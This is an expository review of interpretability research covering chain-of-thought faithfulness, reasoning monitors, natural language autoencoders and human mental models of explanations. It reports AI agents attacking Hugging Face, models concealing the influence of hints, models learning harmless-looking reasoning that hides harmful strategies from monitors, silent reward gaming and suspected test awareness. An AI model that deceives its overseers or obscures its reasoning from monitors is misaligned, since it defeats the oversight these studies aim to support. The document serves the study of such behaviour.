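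METR is cautious about the motives. Its investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and they found the two leading motives hard to separate. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and seemed to hope to find something useful. Written reasoning can also misrepresent why a language model acted. The investigators couldn't query the main language model involved, so they couldn't rerun it with a suspected motive removed. Their evidence is much more extensive than that from the poems, but it lacks the interventions that made the poem experiment convincing.

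The agents' apparent altruism is harder to interpret. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and wrote that they were doing it for their "peers". But other agents had also sent them requests, which they may have taken as instructions. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which METR had no remit to investigate. A wish to help, obedience and a trained habit could each explain these actions. Testing whether agents help when nobody has asked, and whether they follow pointless requests, would help distinguish a wish to help from obedience.

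### What human-like description gets wrong, and what is lost without it

The most practical objection to describing language models in human terms is that it leads people to expect human patterns of competence. Someone who can do advanced mathematics doesn't normally claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, but language models have made this mistake. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its chain of thought, answered no, and then changed its answer to yes. Certain near-gibberish strings can also make language models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, which no ordinary human motive explains.

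Marks and colleagues reply that a character can behave oddly because its author lacks skill. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know any better. Marks and colleagues would count the line against their picture only if it served some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. Their reply is reasonable when a model miscounts the letters in a word, because the network may be unable to count them. But it makes the picture easy to protect, because supporters can credit human-like behaviour to the character and blame everything else on the network's limitations. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance which failures they expect from limited ability.

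Describing a model in human terms can also lead an auditor to look in the wrong place. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice as a liar, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads the user even though Bob isn't lying, so an auditor who searched the activations for signs that the character was being dishonest could find nothing.

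Refusing to use any human terms can also make a model's behavior harder to predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse at those times. Whether or not it felt anything, an observer who thought of it as "panicking" would know to expect mistakes.

The same choice affects how developers train an assistant. If they want it to keep its system prompt confidential, they could train it to claim not to know the prompt or to say that it can't reveal it. Both answers protect the prompt, but Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the false one would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. They don't report testing this, but developers could train two copies of a network, one on each answer, and compare how often each lies about other things.

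It is uncertain how long the character picture will remain useful. Marks and colleagues did not notice it getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but this is an informal impression. Networks that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning, without human examples, developed goal-directed play without a persona. More training of that kind could give a language model goals that don't come from its character. Knowing its character would then not be enough to predict its behaviour.

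## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

METR's investigators inferred the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face partly from what the agents wrote while they worked. Reading such text is much faster than tracing a network's computation, but how much it reveals depends on where it came from.

A chain of thought comes before the answer. The network processes its tokens in later forward passes, so the text can affect the answer but may not. An explanation that a user asks for after the answer can't have affected it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave this kind of explanation when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Decoded text comes from a separate network that researchers have trained to turn a language model's activations into sentences, so the original model doesn't choose the words.

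### Planting a hint and looking for a mention

Researchers can test a chain of thought by adding something to the prompt that should influence the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. Suppose a language model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, this time adding a note that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the note probably made the difference, and they can check whether the chain of thought admits it. Over many questions,

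disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer.

If 200 answers switch after a hint is added and 50 of their chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the disclosure rate is 25%. The rate excludes answers that stay the same, because the hint may not have affected them. Some answers would switch without the hint because of random sampling, so researchers also need to know how often that happens.

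*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought contained no mention of the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

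Chen and colleagues (2025) gave explicit hints to newer models that write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans ran a different test, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same training in reasoning, did so 7% of the time. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show that how often a model mentions a hint depends on the hints and questions as well as the model.

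Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint tests can make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. A model might fail to mention a hint but still use most of the steps it wrote. The tests can also make chains of thought look more faithful than they are, since a model that always admits to using hints may leave out other influences.

Researchers can sometimes look inside the network to see how a hint affected its reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Claude's chain of thought gave a cosine as 0.8 and used this to reach 4. The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have seen an ordinary derivation.

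### What a faithful chain of thought would need

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, so that changing a step can change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the written reasoning and not on unstated factors. The account must include every important cause. Finally, the reasoning should be sound, though they acknowledge that this isn't strictly necessary. This last requirement is odd, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it.

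They illustrate one kind of failure with a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. A model might write that the third side is 16 cm, then add 13 cm to the other two sides without comment and give the correct perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33 cm, so the answer must have come partly from something the model didn't write. Arcuschin and colleagues documented silent corrections like this in real chains of thought.

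Another way to test a step is to delete it. Lanham and colleagues removed "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. It may have remembered the answer or calculated it another way. A changed answer would have been harder to interpret, because deleting a step can produce text the model would never have written, and the strange text itself might have changed the answer.

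Barez and colleagues think such mismatches are likely to persist because a transformer does many things in parallel, as when Claude used two paths to add 36 and 59, while a chain of thought presents one step after another. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from smaller models. Any useful account leaves out most of the computation, so this difference doesn't make every chain of thought misleading. Barez and colleagues accept this, and ask only that the account include the causes that matter.

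To see how researchers use chains of thought, they also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject. It classified 217 as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that a chain of thought reflects the model's computation. The proportion was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. GPT-4o worked from excerpts, although the researchers added further checks for medicine and other high-stakes fields. The count covers only published research, and hospitals and companies may use the systems differently.

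### Monitoring reasoning that the model needs

Korbak and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning text can still be useful for monitoring, especially when a language model can't do a task without it. The structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect this. Each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and a result from the last layer can reach the early layers again only through the token that the sampling program adds to the text. If a calculation or plan needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down some intermediate results, which a monitor can read.

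A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being a full explanation. If an agent has to write out a complicated plan to cheat, a monitor can catch it even if the chain of thought omits much else. Following a hint takes almost no calculation, so the low disclosure rates in hint tests are weak evidence about harder tasks. They are better evidence about simple misbehaviour, which a model could carry out without writing anything about it.

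Barez and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend that developers keep using chains of thought for monitoring, and note that these may be more faithful on hard tasks. They object to treating chains of thought as explanations without further tests. It is still unclear which tasks require written reasoning, and finding out takes a lot of work because researchers have to test many chains of thought for each task.

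Even reasoning that a model needs for its task helps a monitor only if it stays readable. The 2025 paper, which several OpenAI researchers co-wrote, called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Baker and colleagues found that when developers rewarded models for chains of thought that satisfied a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models.

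### Training a language model to explain itself

Language models learn to write explanations largely from human text, which contains no descriptions of the models' activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to supply such descriptions in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing methods to answer questions about a language model's internals, then trained "explainer" models on tens of thousands of those answers.

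| Question for the explainer | How the researchers obtained the answer |
|---|---|
| What kinds of text activate this feature? | An automated search for the description that best predicted the feature's activity |
| What would happen to the output if an activation came from a different prompt? | They swapped the activation and ran the model |
| What would happen to the answer if part of the prompt were missing? | They removed that part and ran the model again |

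The last question uses the hint test as a training exercise. The explainer might have to predict whether the model would still answer B without the words "Hint: B", and the researchers can check the prediction by removing the hint.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. Their main target was Llama 3.1 8B. For "self-explanation", they trained a copy of the target to explain the unchanged original, so the explainer isn't strictly the model whose computation it describes. To ask about a feature, they inserted the feature's direction into the explainer as if it were a word's vector.

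They judged the feature descriptions in two ways. In the first, another language model rated how closely each description matched a reference label, using 1,550 features held out of training. Its ratings agreed with people's about 81% of the time. In the second, a program used each description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and they compared its predictions with the real activity. The second method also worked for whole activations, which have no reference labels. Both scores below are out of 100.

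| Explainer | Match with labels for new features | Prediction score for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with better-matched activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

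The copy of the target did better than Qwen3 and the much larger Llama, but the target's close relative did just as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, not from knowledge that a model has only of itself. The larger Llama's results support this. It needed a translation from the target's activations because its vectors have a different length, and it improved a lot when the researchers trained that translation beforehand. Li and colleagues also found that explanations were better when the explainer and target were more similar.

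For a developer, similarity may be enough. The self-explainer needed only 0.8% of the training examples to match the results of copying known labels. But it learned from automated labels, so it could also learn their mistakes. On new features, its descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the reference labels did. A correct description of what activates a feature also doesn't show whether the feature mattered to a particular answer, or whether reading the description helps people predict outputs better.

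### Turning an activation into text and back

Li and colleagues needed an answer for every training question. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, can learn to describe activations without a correct description of each one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to three Claude models. Training works as follows:

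1. The researchers run the language model on a text, record the residual stream at one position and layer, and scale this activation *h* to a length of 1.
2. A copy of the model, called the activation verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word's vector and writes a description.
3. Another copy, the activation reconstructor, reads the description without seeing *h* and produces a new vector *ĥ*. It has only the layers up to the one where the researchers recorded *h*.
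4. A program calculates the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − average reconstruction error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation.

If the average reconstruction error is 0.08 and guessing the mean would give 0.32, the FVE is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.32 = 0.75. The NLAs for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8. Researchers outside Anthropic reached 0.7 with a Qwen model, according to *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*.

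Reducing the reconstruction error doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of texts, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each text. This first stage gave an FVE of only 0.3 to 0.4, and later training penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from what it had learned in that stage. An NLA's descriptions therefore get their fluent style from another model's guesses, and their fluency is not evidence that the descriptions are true.

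### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

Blopig's *Peering Inside the Black Box*, an introduction for beginners, treats a successful round trip from activation to text and back as the reason to accept the text as an accurate account of the model's thoughts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this doesn't follow, because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Someone who reads about "the 330-metre green tower in Paris" will picture the Eiffel Tower, even though it isn't green, because the height and city are enough to identify it.

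The reconstructor reads the whole description and receives a single score, so one false sentence may hardly change the vector. A false detail can even improve the reconstruction. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular source that the text didn't mention, but the name could still move the reconstruction towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims from descriptions. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. The results for individual texts were too noisy to show reliably which claims were true.

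Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstruction. Their claims were more often right about general themes than about names and quotations, and were more likely to be true when they appeared at several neighbouring positions. The paper therefore recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. Readers can check a quotation against the original text, but they have no such record for checking a claim about what the model intended.

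Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. The reconstructor stood in for a human monitor but, unlike a human, could compare accounts with the real activation. It ranked the correct account above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival account differed only by one false claim, it ranked the correct account higher just 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

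That second test had only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with guessing. Denamganaï also used an NLA's own descriptions as the correct accounts, some of which may already have contained errors. But the pattern is to be expected, since the reconstructor is never trained to choose between two accounts of the same activation.

The two copies could also produce good reconstructions from misleading text by using a secret code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Denamganaï got a similar result by having an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions. The false details are therefore unlikely to be mainly a code.

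### Checking a decoded claim against the model

An intervention can provide evidence that reconstruction can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit again, with Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's description of Claude's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere, then turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors and added the difference to the activation. Claude changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This supports the claim that the activation influenced the rhyme, although the edit might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely.

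Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, Claude gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could represent the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, and still respond to the edit in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

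A decoder may also describe the text instead of the activation, by working out the nearby words from the activation and rewording them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this objection "text inversion". One test uses models that researchers have trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Decoders trained on the original versions of these models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied the word from the model's own text, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

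Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead decoded the difference between the activations of each secret-keeping model and its original. If both models process the same text, subtracting one activation from the other should remove much of what the text contributes. Decoding the difference recovered the secret word for most of the models. This result is better evidence that the decoder was detecting something training had added, though the researchers knew there was a secret to look for.

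Other decoders, called activation oracles, answer questions about an activation. A researcher can ask whether the activation represents the situation as a test, but the question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated story about making a brand name memorable. An NLA receives no question, so it has less information from which to construct a plausible answer.

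The hardest claims to check concern beliefs that the model never states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They also changed as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened a direction associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing an artificial-looking prompt would pass the same checks, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

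A decoder can also miss a suspicion that the model has stated. In a simulation that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the possibility of a test appeared more often in Claude's written reasoning than in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers had decoded only 50 positions from responses thousands of tokens long, but the suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of positions right beside the words in which Claude stated it.

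## Do accurate explanations give people accurate mental models?

An explanation can match a network closely and still leave its reader with a wrong mental model. Researchers therefore have to test readers, usually by asking them to predict what the system will output.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the system's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. For example, someone who knows that a language model answered no to "Do all birds fly?" might have to predict its answer to "Do some birds fly?"

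A high score doesn't show that an explanation helped. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 90% of them right. A person who judges every review correctly will predict 90% of the program's labels without knowing anything about how it works. Researchers therefore need to know how well people predict without the explanation:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

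They can also choose test reviews so that the program is wrong about half of them. Someone who just labels the reviews correctly then scores 50%, and can score higher only by matching some of the program's mistakes.

Explanations can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that avoids this. People first learn what the task is, then study examples with the system's outputs and explanations, and then predict its outputs for new inputs without seeing explanations. A study that shows explanations during the test has to make sure they don't reveal the output.

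### A classifier with a known rule

Nobody knows exactly how correct an explanation of a real network is. For *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore invented a classifier whose rule they knew. It sorted jagged lines of 200 points into classes A and B. Each line was a random walk with an extra peak (class A) or valley (class B) that was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the line. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so it was hard to see which one mattered.

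A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that the classifier supposedly used. It didn't show whether that part was a peak or a valley, so people still had to work out the rule from the line. In the fully correct version, the highlighted strip was centred on the extra peak or valley. In the others, the researchers moved the strip sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped.

The 200 participants were not specialists. The researchers recruited them online and required a bachelor's degree, and about a third reported a technical background. The researchers randomly assigned each person one level of correctness. Participants predicted the class of 20 training lines, seeing the classifier's answer after each one, and then predicted the class of 20 test lines without feedback. Guessing would get 50% right on average.

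| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point rise. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully further between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

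Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. But people's accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing, so it had little room to fall. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit the results about as well.

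Even at 70%, the strip covered about 21 of the 30 points that mattered, so someone who already knew the rule could probably have used it. The errors may have hurt performance mainly by making the rule harder to discover in training. The experiment can't confirm this because each person saw heatmaps of the same correctness in both parts. It also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

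The averages don't show a split among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, which someone guessing would do only about 6 times in 1,000, while others stayed near 50%. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 lines right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who caught on.

It is unclear why so many people failed even with correct explanations. Some may not have understood what the heatmap was for. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, not the line underneath.

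Other people predicted well but gave the wrong rule or none. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 mentioned peaks or valleys, 9 named something else, and 2 reported no pattern. Luck is unlikely to explain their high scores. Those who didn't mention peaks or valleys may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, and short written answers are also hard to classify. Still, an auditor who predicts a system's outputs correctly could give a wrong account of why it produces them.

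People's ratings of their own understanding did not reliably show who understood. When the heatmaps were 100% correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although most participants at those two levels did little better than guessing. Ratings correlated weakly or moderately with participants' accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and hardly at all otherwise.

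### Do language models' explanations of themselves help?

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which people can read without training. Such an explanation may not be faithful, but it could still help someone predict the model's other answers. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 volunteers, using GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions.

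The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the altered version. They then predicted again, this time also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, which was either its chain of thought or a justification it had written afterwards.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study was too small to measure a gain of this size reliably, and people may have become more confident partly because they were considering the question again. But a gain of two percentage points doesn't justify that much extra confidence.

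People's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was altered. When only a quantity changed, as from "all birds" to "some birds", they were right 82% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it. When the new question reversed an assumption, for instance by replacing a king with a president, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, which is worse than guessing.

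Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion people could apply to the new question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned programmes that give school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict its answer about how many students were guaranteed lunch. In another, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

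The researchers also gave the task to two AI judges, language models that stood in for people. On average, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. These figures include explanations from two other language models, so they aren't directly comparable with the volunteers' results. The judges also had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so part of their gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people had also answered, the AI and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. Anyone who used only AI judges would have greatly overestimated how much these explanations help people.

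*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three small language models would answer questions about a passage. Giving GPT-5-mini a model's chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points. The most important sentence added 10 to 17 points, and a justification written after the answer added 3 to 4. The word with the highest attribution score added almost nothing.

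The researchers then checked whether GPT-5-mini was learning about the particular model or just about the passage. They gave it one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's chain of thought added 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, and 18 points on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. So about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on the explanation coming from the model being predicted.

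In one example, the question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought pointed out that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine. This hint helps predict how any competent model would answer. Researchers can separate such hints from information about the particular model by comparing accuracy given its explanation with accuracy given another model's explanation, but not by comparing it with accuracy given no explanation.

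### AI stand-ins can ignore the explanation

AI stand-ins are popular because experiments with people are slow and expensive. *ConSim* covered 24,560 experimental set-ups for about $7, using GPT-4o mini as the stand-in. In these set-ups, a classifier sorted texts, such as biographies by occupation, and the stand-in tried to predict the classifier's labels after reading about the concepts the classifier used.

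*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that such stand-ins can predict well without using the explanations. It tested four language models as stand-ins, with three types of explanation: concepts, attribution scores for words, and written reasons. Explanations improved predictions only slightly for three of the models. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the opposite pattern.

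The classifier was wrong about half of the test texts, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would have scored 50%. Yet on several datasets, stand-ins scored over 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. Even if they had predicted every one of the classifier's correct answers, they would have needed to match 40% of its mistakes to do this:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

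The participants had seen no examples of the classifier's outputs, so they probably found many of the same texts confusing. On a set of film reviews, they gave the true label almost every time, whatever explanation they received.

The content of the explanations often made little difference. In a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the dentist class with academic words such as "Professor", which counted against the label. Another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted towards it. The stand-ins averaged 71.2% with either explanation.

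*ConSim* had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to try to prevent this. But the stand-ins could then do well if an explanation revealed the hidden names. In the later study, a sham explanation beat every real concept-based method. It linked "Class 0" with "surgeon", for example, but contained nothing about how the classifier made its decisions.

A high automated score can therefore come from a stand-in's own ability to do the task or from leaked labels. An explanation that adds little to the score may be useless, or the stand-in may have ignored it. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, using several stand-ins, comparing each method with a sham that leaks the labels, and choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset whose classes were easily confused emotions. The jagged lines in Baer's experiment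 would be another suitable task, because general knowledge doesn't help much with them.

The stand-ins in this study had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason step by step, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. The results also don't prove that the stand-ins never used the explanations. But researchers who want to know what people learn from an explanation still need to test people.

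### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand things such as tides and rainbows, and lower their estimates after trying to explain them. This overestimate is called the illusion of explanatory depth. One suggested cause is that people who can name a system's main parts assume they also know how those parts work together.

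Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people using an AI system in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the risk that borrowers would fail to repay a loan. A table listed 16 loan requests and used colours and SHAP scores to show how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

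Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own. They were educated laypeople, and the system was not a neural network. The participants explored the table, wrote an explanation of how the system worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw the right answers. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Step they had just completed | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
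|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without SHAP | not tested | 4.33 |
| Exploring predictions with SHAP | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the right answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the table. The two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The improvement over guessing could have come from what they learned during the study or from what they already knew about loans. The study can't separate the two because nobody answered the questions before seeing SHAP.

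Only the moderated group clearly showed the original illusion, in which people discover how little they know when they try to explain something. The crowd workers lowered their ratings only after seeing their results, which is reasonable for anyone who has just got most of a test wrong. They also spent about 7 minutes on their explanations, compared with 11 for the moderated group, so they may not have tried hard enough to notice what was missing.

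SHAP explains one prediction at a time, and people had trouble working out from those explanations how the whole system behaved. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, overlooking another input that also mattered. The effect of one input could depend on the others, so a rule that fit several borrowers might fail for the next. People could therefore infer a wrong general rule even if the explanation for every borrower in the table was mathematically correct.

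### Letting beginners experiment on a language model

People might form better mental models if they could test their ideas on a network themselves. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) started with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens to read tokens from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then investigated their own questions.

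Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student wasn't sure how to draw firm conclusions from this about the model's general behaviour. Others struggled to design an experiment with more than one prompt, or found the heatmaps hard to connect with the network. Several also wanted to change an activation to see whether the model used it.

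Some students, mainly those who had been most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain how language models produce text. One who had studied computer science wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues think these students came to see their own knowledge more realistically. That is plausible, since the students were making competent observations, but the workshop didn't test their understanding.

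The researchers then built PatchLens, a website where people can read activations as tokens and drag them from one prompt to another. In their example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Dragging in an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris".

An experiment with 61 non-specialists compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a transformer. On average, PatchLens users answered 7.44 of 13 questions about language models correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The difference was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a 2.78-question advantage for Transformer Explainer to a 0.34-question advantage for PatchLens. PatchLens users nevertheless rated their understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30.

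The tools did lead to different behaviour. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many adapted questions from the tutorial. For example, the tutorial mentioned a favourite colour without naming it to show that the model has only the information in its prompt, and one person tried the same thing with a favourite pet. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding.

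But people can run many experiments without getting better at predicting a model, and participants in this study weren't asked to predict the model's outputs. The study also had no comparison group without a tool and tested participants' knowledge only after they had used one, so it can't show how much either group learned.

### How much applies to specialists?

None of these experiments focused on people who build or audit neural networks, but the results still give those people a reason to test their own understanding. Data scientists in the census exercise were also highly confident while missing faults, so experience with machine learning doesn't prevent misplaced confidence. A developer who finds an explanation convincing can check it by writing down predictions for new inputs before running the system on them.

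The results also undermine the assumption that a more faithful explanation is always more useful to its reader. A faithfulness score for a company's explanation tool isn't evidence of what its engineers learn from the tool. But Baer's 70% can't be applied to other faithfulness scores. It measures how far a highlighted strip overlaps a peak or valley, so it isn't evidence that a circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.7 is useless to a researcher.

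Specialists might do considerably better than these participants. They know what an attribution score measures, and they can spend days on a system and run their own interventions, whereas half of Baer's participants finished within about 12 minutes. But specialists also work with systems far more complicated than a classifier with one rule. Their knowledge could help them notice a bad explanation or lead them to rationalize it, as some people did with the scrambled charts of census data.

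Researchers could test this by building a network to follow a known rule, then giving explanations of it to developers and auditors who haven't seen it before. One comparison group would get no explanation, and another would get an explanation of a different network. Everyone would be asked to predict the network's outputs and say what rule it follows.

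## Do mental models help developers find and fix faults?

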